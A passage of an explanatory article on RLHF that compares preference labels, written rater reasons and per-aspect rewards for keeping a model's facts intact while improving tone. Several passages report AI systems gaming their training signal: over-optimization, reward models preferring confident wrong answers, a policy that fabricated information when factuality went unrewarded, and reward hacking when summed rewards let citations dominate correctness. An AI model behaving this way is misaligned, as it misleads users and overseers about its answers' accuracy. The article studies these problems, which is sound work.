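# Written reasons versus scalar rewards in RLHF: do they keep facts intact while improving framing?

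## How a rater's judgment becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This gives it a good deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful, polite or truthful. In RLHF, human raters compare the model's answers, and a training algorithm then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they chose.

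The training algorithm usually receives only a record that the rater preferred one answer to another. The rater may have rejected an answer because it was false, or because it was true but rude, and the record doesn't include the reason. If rudeness was the only problem, training might still change the facts. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Written reasons might preserve the facts while improving the presentation, but well-designed scores might do the same, and written reasons might repeat the raters' mistakes. The result depends largely on how the rater's judgment is turned into a training signal.

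### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of the pipeline that became standard. The team used it to turn GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, into an assistant called InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers to each prompt in a larger set, and contractors ranked four to nine at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers give 36), and each pair yields a preference label, which records that a rater chose one answer over another but not why. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

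People cannot rate the millions of answers that training goes through, so a reward model stands in for them. It is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the scalar reward, for a prompt and a whole answer. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

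Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the scalar reward for answer $y$. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, this probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if the reward for $y_1$ is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF that the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

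Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ so that the choices raters really made come out as probable as possible. In other words, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all the labels. If the model scores the chosen answer one point too low, the loss on that pair is 1.31; one point ahead, it is 0.31. Nothing else about the two answers enters the formula, apart from whatever the reward model can pick up from their text.

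### From the reward to the policy

The language model now becomes the policy, which is the term for the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The full objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

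The policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts 0.23 points from the reward for an answer that has become ten times more likely than at the start.

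The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers, and it limits over-optimization, the stage of training when the learned reward still rises while true quality falls. However, it penalizes a change in tone and a change in a factual claim equally if they move the probabilities by the same amount.

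Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution to the objective above. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ for a reward $r$ is the reference policy, reweighted:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. Putting the policy in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that developers can compute from preference labels alone:

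$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ measures how much more likely answer $y$ is under the policy than under the reference. It replaces the reward model's score in the earlier loss. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both scores are zero and the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 50%. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs the policy still orders wrongly. The rater's judgment enters only through the choice of which answer to label $y_w$.

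### One label, several possible judgments

Suppose a user with a runny nose asks whether antibiotics cure a cold, and we have three answers to consider. Antibiotics don't cure colds, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria.

- Answer A is correct and dismissive: "No. Colds are viral. Anyone could look this up."
- Answer B is wrong and kind: "Sorry you feel so rough! Yes, a course of antibiotics should clear it up within days."
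- Answer C is correct and kind: "Sorry you feel so rough! Antibiotics won't help, because a virus causes a cold. Rest can ease it, and it should pass in a week or so."

The rater sees only A and B, and prefers B. The dataset gains one entry, and a good deal is now impossible to recover from it:

- Did the rater notice that B is false? Someone who believes in antibiotics for colds leaves the same record as someone who knows better but hates being talked down to.
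- What was wrong with A? The tone, the brevity and the lack of any advice are all candidates, and so is the correct claim itself.
- How much did it matter? Some interfaces do ask. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, but as Lambert, in *Preference Data*, notes, the developers reduced it to a binary signal for the reward model. Llama 2's developers put the strength of preference back in, as a margin between the two rewards; for Llama 3 they dropped it again.
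- Which criterion came first? For InstructGPT's training data, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness ahead when criteria conflicted. For the final evaluations they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead. One careful rater could label this pair both ways.
- Is B any good? A chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen. The label contains nothing about C, which the rater would presumably have liked best.

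For InstructGPT, contractors recorded some of this information on a form that included an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 and a yes-or-no mark for "hallucination", meaning made-up information. The reward model's loss uses neither. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, the one number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, taste, and the rater's own psychology and culture. DPO compresses the judgment just as much. An update on this pair makes all of B more likely relative to A, including both the sympathy and the false claim.

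### The same judgment with its reasons

Say the rater did notice the error, and minded the tone more. The table shows that one judgment in four forms.

| Form | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| Preference label | B over A |
| Free text | "I'd rather get B because it's friendly and A is rude. But B is wrong: antibiotics do nothing for a cold. A has that right." |
| Separate points | A, accuracy: correct, keep. A, tone: dismissive, soften. B, accuracy: false, correct it. B, tone: warm, keep. |
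| Ratings per aspect (1 to 5) | A: accuracy 5, tone 1. B: accuracy 1, tone 5. |

A reason is a rater's written statement of what was right or wrong with an answer. Papers also call it a rationale, a critique or language feedback. Structured feedback sorts reasons into separate points or named aspects. Ratings per aspect keep the named aspects but replace the words with numbers. Any of these richer forms would distinguish this rater from one who believes B and would have said that A is wrong as well as rude, though the second rater's reasons might not help the policy.

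Richer feedback still has to be turned into an update to the model's weights. The ratings in the table add up to six for both answers, so somebody must decide how to weigh accuracy against tone before ranking the pair. With the preference label, the rater made that decision without stating it. Free text fits neither of the losses above. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) offered an early solution: show a language model the prompt, its answer and the written feedback, have it write several revisions, pick the one that best incorporates the feedback, and fine-tune on it. Applied to A with the comment "right, but rude", this procedure could produce something close to C, a text that no comparison of A and B contains. The model must be able to follow the comment, however. On a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the smallest GPT-3 succeeded 1% of the time and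 the largest 38.5%, though little can be inferred about current models from these 2022 results.

Other methods keep more of the standard RLHF process. Wu's (2025) survey of reward methods, *Sailing by the Stars*, describes reward models that write a critique, models that output both a critique and a score, and training that scores separate segments of an answer for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Wu finds that scalar rewards remain the most common because they are simple and reinforcement learning can use them directly. Lambert similarly concludes that written critiques provide a richer signal but are harder to collect and not much used in practice.

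### Stored and expressed knowledge

To find out whether any of these signals damages a model's facts, one has to say what it is for a model to have a fact. Stored knowledge is a fact encoded in the model's weights, whether or not the model states it when asked. Expressed knowledge is a fact the model does state when asked. For a given question,

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Pr(\text{stored}) \times \Pr(\text{expressed given stored})$$

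Suppose a model stores 96% of a set of facts and expresses three quarters of those it stores, so it answers 72% of the questions correctly. If accuracy falls to 58% after training, the model may have lost a fifth of its stored facts, or it may have lost none and now express only 60% of them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two kinds of damage, which need different repairs.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the two factors for 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in more than half of its sampled attempts when given the passage where it originally appeared. They counted it as known only if the model passed the same threshold on each of four plain questions, two of which gave the usual answer and asked for the usual subject. GPT-5 and Gemini-3, frontier models at the time,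 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they did not first write out intermediate reasoning ("thinking"). For these models at least, expression was the weaker factor by a wide margin.

The product formula leaves out correct answers based on facts the model hasn't stored. This omission hardly matters on the strict test of Calderon and colleagues, where facts known without thinking but not encoded made up fewer than 0.5% of cases. With thinking switched on, though, a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from others. The benchmark's facts are also hard to guess, whereas a model with no medical knowledge would get the yes-or-no antibiotics question right about half the time, so a serious test would need questions that are harder to guess.

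Two other methods point to the same gap between what a model stores and what it expresses. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. It scores answers externally, from the model's output probabilities, and internally, with a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states. Across three open models, the internal score showed an average of 40% more knowledge in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

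Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Stored knowledge is the likelier explanation, because a random first token lowered accuracy and the models could also reach most of the corrected answers through their own sampled reasoning. But a correction does not prove that the model had stored the fact, because the cue gives away part of the answer.

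A policy trained on many labels like "B over A" could begin telling users that antibiotics cure colds even though its weights still encode that they don't. Anyone who tested the policy only by asking it questions would mistakenly conclude that it had lost the fact.

### Where framing shades into content

Framing is how an answer presents its claims: its tone, order, length, format and wording. Framing is fairly easy to separate from factual content when comparing A and C. Both deny that antibiotics cure a cold and differ mainly in how they say it, though C also adds some advice.

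When preference training makes an answer longer, it can also add claims. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert compares an open model's answers to the question of what RLHF is, before and after preference training with DPO. The earlier answer is four plain paragraphs, and the later one is longer, with headings and numbered lists. Lambert judges the information similar, and it mostly is, but the later answer also names inverse reinforcement learning as one of the techniques in use, which the earlier one does not.

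True statements can also mislead by what they leave out. A kind answer might tell the user that most people who take antibiotics for a cold feel better within a week or so. That is true because most colds pass in that time anyway, but a reader who isn't told this will believe B. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, built a benchmark for this kind of distortion. They gave models three favorable and three adverse facts about a decision and asked for two summaries, one neutral and one on behalf of an institution with a goal such as raising enrollment. They then measured separately which facts appeared, how much text each side got, which side came first, whether the numbers were kept, and how favorable the wording was. Adding the goal rarely changed which facts appeared. It mostly put the favorable ones earlier and slanted the wording, as when a maximum of 8,900 dollars becomes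 "just" 8,900 dollars.

Their word "framing" covers only that last measure, which is narrower than the sense used here, but the separation is still worth copying. Order and emphasis can reasonably count as framing. An omission counts as content when the missing fact would change what a reader concludes, and it needs a separate check because the usual automatic judges are bad at detecting it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared eight judge designs on clinical notes. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 (chance) and 0.63 on omissions.

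Hedging is the hardest case because it can change both tone and content. "Antibiotics probably won't help" sounds softer than "antibiotics won't help", but it also claims less. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that a sound reward model, when capable of the task, should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged incorrect, and direct incorrect answers. The reward models it tested instead favored unhedged incorrect answers over hedged ones, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. Human raters show part of the same bias. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they mark down hedging words but do not similarly reward emphatic certainty.

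If stated confidence counted as framing, a policy that dropped every hedge would appear to have changed only its style. If it counted as accuracy, a policy that learned to admit doubt might look as though it had forgotten something. It therefore needs its own measure, and Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a suitable one, which they take from earlier work:

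$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a} |D(a) - C(a)|$$

The sum runs over the $n$ assertions $a$ in an answer. $D(a)$ is how certain an assertion sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1 that draws on studies of how people read hedging words. On this scale, "possible" covers 0.40 to 0.55 and "very likely" covers 0.80 to 0.90. $C(a)$ is the model's confidence, estimated as the share of its other sampled answers that do not contradict the assertion. If 15% of a model's samples contradict the claim that antibiotics don't cure colds, $C$ is 0.85 and "very likely" matches the model's confidence.

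Eikema and colleagues then fine-tuned models on their own answers, with hedges added to match $C$. For one 13-billion-parameter model, a corpus-level version of the score, on which 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on the main test set. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three test sets. The training didn't use raters' reasons, but the result shows that training can change stated confidence substantially while leaving the claims nearly unchanged.

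## The case that written reasons separate facts from framing

A preference label records a choice between two answers, so it conveys at most one bit of information. It conveys less when the choice is predictable. If raters pick one kind of answer 73% of the time, each label conveys about 0.84 bits. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, find it surprising that training works as well as it does with so little information. They place written feedback between a score and a full demonstration. It can locate an error or name a broken constraint, and it takes less effort than writing out the right answer.

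Even a fine-grained scalar reward can give the same score to answers with different faults. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques that might both become a reward of 0.8, one of an answer that is redundant but correct and one of an answer that is compact but full of typos. If the second answer had a false claim instead of typos, the same score could cover one answer whose facts should stay and another whose facts should change. If the feedback describes the fault, training can in principle correct it and leave the rest of the answer alone.

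Some questions stay open however many labels a developer buys. This is a stronger argument for written reasons than counting bits, since a developer who needs more bits can buy more labels.

### What the labels leave open

Suppose a rater's reward for an answer is the sum of two parts:

$$r(y) = a\,t(y) + b\,f(y)$$

Here $t(y)$ is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, and $f(y)$ is 1 if it is well framed and 0 if it is not. The weights $a$ and $b$ are how much the rater values truth and good framing. In the antibiotics example, A (true and dismissive) gets a reward of $a$, B (false and kind) gets $b$, and C (true and kind) gets $a+b$. A fourth answer, D (false and dismissive), gets 0.

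Now let every pair in the dataset look like A against B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose B with probability $\sigma(b-a)$. If they choose it 73% of the time, then $b-a=1$, and the data contain nothing else about the two weights. Very different raters fit equally well:

| Weights $(a, b)$ | B over A | C over B | C over A | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 73% | 88% | 95% | C |
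| (0, 1) | 73% | 50% | 73% | B and C tie |
| (−1, 0) | 73% | 27% | 50% | B and D tie |

The first rater values truth, but values good framing slightly more. The second is indifferent to truth, and the third penalizes it. A policy trained on the first reward should learn to write C, while one trained on the third should learn to make false claims. Another million pairs like A and B would give a more precise estimate of $b-a$ but would not help distinguish the three rows.

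The row that training ends up near then depends on the starting point, not on the raters. In this two-weight model, every update moves $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts in opposite directions. Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) therefore ends at (−½, ½), so truth gets a negative weight even if no rater objected to it. A real reward model starts from a pretrained language model and takes text as input instead of two features, so it needn't end there, but its result would still depend on its starting point rather than the labels.

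Comparing other combinations would also determine $a$ and $b$, without written reasons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives the usual condition for a linear reward, which is that the feature differences between compared options must span every dimension. All the differences between A and B lie along one line, $(-1, 1)$. Comparing C with B adds the missing direction. If raters choose C 88% of the time, then $a=2$ and so $b=3$.

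But in answers from real models, different qualities are often correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested the effect of this on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for qualities including truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a known reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two qualities in training. Then they tested the reward models on answers where the qualities conflicted. Accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated data, 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, and 57.8% at 0.9. On new answers that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary validation set would have hidden most of the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

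That problem is milder than the one in the table because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, enough labels would recover the weights unless the correlation is perfect. Their main remedy is to build pairs that deliberately vary chosen qualities. They also suggest collecting rationales, mainly to find out what each user was trying to achieve.

Even a full set of combinations doesn't show why raters choose as they do. If they choose C over B only half the time, they may not care about truth, or they may not have noticed that B is false. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone can't separate what people value from what they attend to and what they choose by default. For any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind won't help, but a rater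 can resolve the ambiguity by writing "I didn't check the medical claim."

### What a reason adds

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to compare the features of two options as well as the options themselves. For A and B, the extra question would be whether the rater prefers A's accuracy or B's. Under their model, the rater answers "A's" with probability $\sigma(a)$, which is 88%, 50% or 27% for the three rows of the table. These answers determine $a$, and the ordinary labels then determine $b$.

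They also use free descriptions. When a rater names the features that mattered, the other features are assumed not to matter, so they are swapped between the two answers and the label is kept. Suppose two raters both prefer B, which is friendly but inaccurate, to A, which is accurate but less friendly. The first writes "because it's friendly", so accuracy is swapped. This creates a new pair in which C, which is friendly and accurate, beats D, which is neither. The second rater believes antibiotics treat colds and writes "because A is wrong", so tone is swapped. This creates the same pair with the opposite label, and D beats C. The first rater's reason therefore increases the weight on accuracy, while the second's reduces it.

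But the swap can't distinguish the first row of the table from the second. Someone who values truth at 2 and someone who values it at 0 might both write only "because it's friendly", since tone did decide the choice. The reason also has to include the point against the chosen answer, as in "B is friendlier, but it is wrong". A form that asks only "why did you choose B?" may never collect that point. Peng and colleagues do collect it by asking about each feature directly, and their user study found that the richer questions didn't significantly increase people's effort. In their tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, the full method also beat versions that used only the choices or only the feature information.

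*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features make rewards learned from preferences worse, and that a policy can score high on such a reward and low on the true one. The closest published test of the identification argument is *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated robots in a case where labels couldn't reveal the right feature. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each training task the larger cube always had the same color, so "prefers large" and "prefers red" fit the labels for the picking task equally well.

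Each label came with a written reason, namely that the cube was larger. The learner split its representation of the robot's behavior into a part aligned with that reason and a remainder. It had to predict the choice from the aligned part alone, while the remainder scored both options about equally. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colors. On the picking task, with two tasks in training, the reward model trained on labels alone was right 60% of the time, and the one trained with reasons was right 82% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons barely improved the labels-only model but raised the other to 91%. With reasons on only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was 78%.

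The same experiment also supports the point about varied pairs. In some of the other tasks the larger cube was blue, so training on more tasks weakened the link between size and color. The labels-only model rose from 54% with one task to 71% with four, not far behind the 77% that the model with reasons reached on four. The reasons were also synthetic: a program attached the same true sentence to every pair, and tired human annotators can't be expected to be as accurate and consistent.

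*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much faster a learner can find a hidden solution if feedback shows where its attempt went wrong. The solution has $L$ steps, with $|S|$ candidates for each step. The paper measures difficulty by the longest run of attempts in which each could still reveal something new about the reward. This length grows as $|S|^L$ if the learner hears only whether the whole solution is right, as $|S|L$ if the feedback locates the first wrong step, and as $L$ if the feedback also corrects that step. For five steps with ten candidates each, the lengths are 100,000, 50 and 5, up to constant factors. The proof requires feedback that is right on average and a learner that can tell which hypotheses the feedback rules out. The largest reduction comes from locating the first wrong step, which a number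 can do without a written reason.

Another theorem supports this view less than it might seem to, because it concerns predicting which answer a rater will choose, not separating the grounds for that choice. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, prove that a model trained with reasons can need less data to make this prediction. The guarantee is strongest when the label almost determines the reason. It is weaker when the reason distinguishes between two equally likely faults, because the label then leaves a full bit of the reason undetermined.

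### People teaching in words

Two experiments show that ordinary people can put useful reasons into words, although neither involved a chatbot. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) paired 208 people as teachers and learners in a game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen, collecting colored shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth, and after each of ten rounds the teacher could send any message. Teachers praised or criticized the learner's performance in 63% of rounds, described which shapes were valuable in 34%, and directed the learner to a better corner in 6%.

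The researchers built a learner that splits each message into a sentiment score $\zeta$ and a list $\mathbf{f}$ of the features it concerns. It then fits feature values $w$ so that $\mathbf{f}^\top w$ matches $\zeta$. "Good job" acts like a score, spreading credit over everything the robot collected that round, whereas "I think Yellow is bad" gives a reason and counts against yellow alone.

Another 148 people then taught three artificial learners. The basic version of this method averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, and a neural network trained on the earlier games averaged 35.0%. A third learner, which also assumed that features a teacher didn't mention weren't worth having, reached 42.8%. Human learners had reached 44.3%, with the advantage of seeing their own scores. In a separate test on recorded messages, the third learner reached 58.2% from descriptions alone and 50.4% from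 praise and criticism alone, so naming the feature did help. But the basic learner reached only 40.6% from descriptions, so much of the benefit came from the assumption about unmentioned features, which suited this game. Sumers and colleagues had no group of teachers who gave only preference labels.

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) did include one. Its 26 participants gave 772 pieces of feedback to an agent crossing a grid of 50 cells. Only the participants could see the correct path. In some runs they chose the better of two attempts, and in others they wrote a comment on a single attempt. GPT-4o, a language model, turned the comments into labels for individual cells, using household objects on the grid as landmarks. Every run had four rounds of feedback.

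The agent learned exactly the right path in 25.5% of runs with comments but in none with preference labels, which also gave a higher average error ($p = 0.0024$). This result depended on two paragraphs of writing advice, which told participants to say which positions were good or bad and not to mention the path itself. Without the advice, people wrote comments like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which the system couldn't use because it could see neither the path nor the star. Their comments then did no better than preference labels ($p = 0.55$), and the agent never learned the exact path. Comments averaged about 17 words in both groups, so the advice changed their content rather than their length.

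The comparison somewhat favors written feedback. "Go above the clock" gives away part of the right answer, which a choice between two attempts cannot do, so some of the advantage comes from corrections rather than reasons. Translating the comments into cell labels also lost a good deal of information. Even with the advice, and with raters who could see the right path, only 70.6% of the labels were correct, compared with 63.7% of those derived from preferences. Comments also did better with a simulated robot arm, but one of the authors wrote the feedback for that test.

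Both experiments support the claim that people's words help a learner work out what those people want. Neither agent had factual knowledge that training could damage, so the experiments can't show that facts stay intact while framing improves.

### A true reason, used selectively

That further step requires the reason to be true. Just and colleagues trained language models on preference pairs with machine-written reasons. A model trained on reasons shuffled among the pairs won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the original reasons, and a model trained on reasons reversed in meaning won 10%. The models were clearly using the content of the reasons, so bad content does harm. Even an honest reason can be wrong. If a rater mistakenly writes "because A is wrong", the reason correctly points to the third row of the table, but a policy trained on it will learn the rater's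 mistake. How often raters make such mistakes is a separate dispute.

The learner also has to apply the reason to the right part of the answer. In Hwang and colleagues' picking task, just adding a second loss for the stated reason gave 62% accuracy after the color swap, barely above the 60% from labels alone. Most of their full method's gain came from restricting what else the learner could use to explain the choice. When they dropped the requirement that everything unrelated to the reason score about equally, average accuracy across two tasks fell from 87% to 73%.

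A language model gets no such restriction merely because its training data contain reasons. Just and colleagues' loss, with $c$ for the written reason, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)\big]$$

The new term trains the policy to write the reason given the two answers and the choice, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. The DPO term is unchanged, so it still favors B as a whole. The formula doesn't link "B is friendlier, but it is wrong" to the incorrect sentence in B, so any separation of facts from framing has to come from whatever the two tasks share inside the model.

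## The case that well-designed scores do the same work

A penalty on one false sentence shows where the error is without a written explanation, and locating errors brought the largest gain in the analysis by Xu and colleagues. On this view, the problem with the standard pipeline is that developers collect one overall judgment and apply it to every part of the answer. Without asking raters to write anything, they could score each aspect separately, select pairs of answers in which irrelevant features don't predict the label, or choose the winning answer on truth alone.

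### A separate reward for each aspect

For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues asked raters to mark errors instead of choosing between answers. Raters labeled each span they highlighted either as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or as factually incorrect or unverifiable, and could also mark the whole answer as incomplete. They often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The team therefore scored factual accuracy for each sentence, relevance for each part of a sentence, and completeness for the whole answer.

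Each kind of error had its own reward model. The relevance and factuality models give +1 to a segment they classify as sound and −1 to one they classify as faulty. The completeness model gives a single score, which it learned from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. During reinforcement learning, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

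Here $R_k$ is the reward model for aspect $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$-th segment that $R_k$ scores. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so the policy receives each segment's score at the segment's last token. The last term is the per-token KL penalty.

Their example is a two-sentence answer. The first sentence wrongly says that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, and the second correctly says that it boils there at a lower temperature. A single preference reward might give the whole answer −0.35, which counts against both sentences. With a separate factuality reward for each sentence, the first gets −0.5 and the second gets +0.5. The algorithm credits each token only with rewards given at that token or later, so the penalty for the first sentence doesn't affect the second.

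For the main experiment, the team built QA-Feedback, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, each paired with passages that contain the relevant information. They first trained T5-large, a small model by current standards, on 1,000 human-written answers. Raters then marked errors in the model's answers to about 2,800 more questions, and the same workers also compared pairs of answers for a conventional preference reward. Each task took about six minutes per question. The table shows the results on the test set, as scored by the three reward models.

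| Training | Relevance (share of segments without error) | Factuality (share of sentences without error) | Completeness (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| One preference reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Three separate rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

The policy trained on three rewards was scored by the same reward models used to train it, which biases the scores in its favor. But human raters who checked answers to 200 test questions also found fewer errors of each kind than with the single reward. On overall quality, they preferred the three-reward policy in 30.5% of cases and the single-reward policy in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The margin is modest, but the single-reward policy had been trained on exactly this kind of overall judgment.

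In this comparison, the labels for single aspects were also easier to learn. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of its pairs correctly, and the overall preference model only 57.2%, so some of the gain may come from cleaner labels rather than from scoring the aspects separately. A second experiment, on reducing toxic language, isolates the effect of where the scorer is applied. Wu and colleagues used the same automatic toxicity scorer in both conditions, applying it to the finished text in one and after every sentence in the other. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores.

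Training without the factuality reward lowered the share of sentences without factual error from the starting policy's 0.735 to 0.640 on the development set, while relevance rose from 0.514 to 0.716. The policy had begun to answer without using the passages, and it fabricated information. So training on other qualities can lower factual accuracy if the total reward has no term for it. Even with all three rewards, raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a third and lowered factuality from 0.860 to 0.760.

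The passages supplied the facts, so these figures measure whether the policy's output was faithful to those passages, not what happened to its stored knowledge.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found on the same data that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models for different numbers of steps, which gave factuality models with accuracies from 64% to 77%, and used each to train T5 policies of three sizes. The pattern held for relevance, factuality and completeness, and they attribute it to overfitting in the most accurate reward models. However, they judged the finished policies with reward models that were 70% to 78% accurate, so some of the apparent improvement may be agreement with a fallible judge. They also used only one dataset and one reward-model architecture. The finding is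 still a reason not to choose an aspect's reward model by its test accuracy alone.

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) keeps the same basic design, using a constant to balance a sentence-level correctness score against a separate preference reward for everything else. Fixed weights remain a weak point. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments on long answers with Llama-3.1-8B, a reward for supporting citations could dominate the correctness reward when the two were simply added. It proposes adjusting the weights during training.

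### Pairs that cancel irrelevant features

Developers can also keep the reward as a single number and change the pairs of answers used for training. If longer answers in a dataset also tend to be true, a policy may learn to favor length even when no rater does, and it will then go wrong wherever long answers are false. Some variants of DPO, such as SamPO, alter the loss to offset such a bias. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loss unchanged and adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features. A coin flip decides which answer in each tie is labeled the winner.

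To see why random labels help, add a third term to the two-weight reward used earlier:

$$r(y) = a\,t(y) + b\,f(y) + c\,\ell(y)$$

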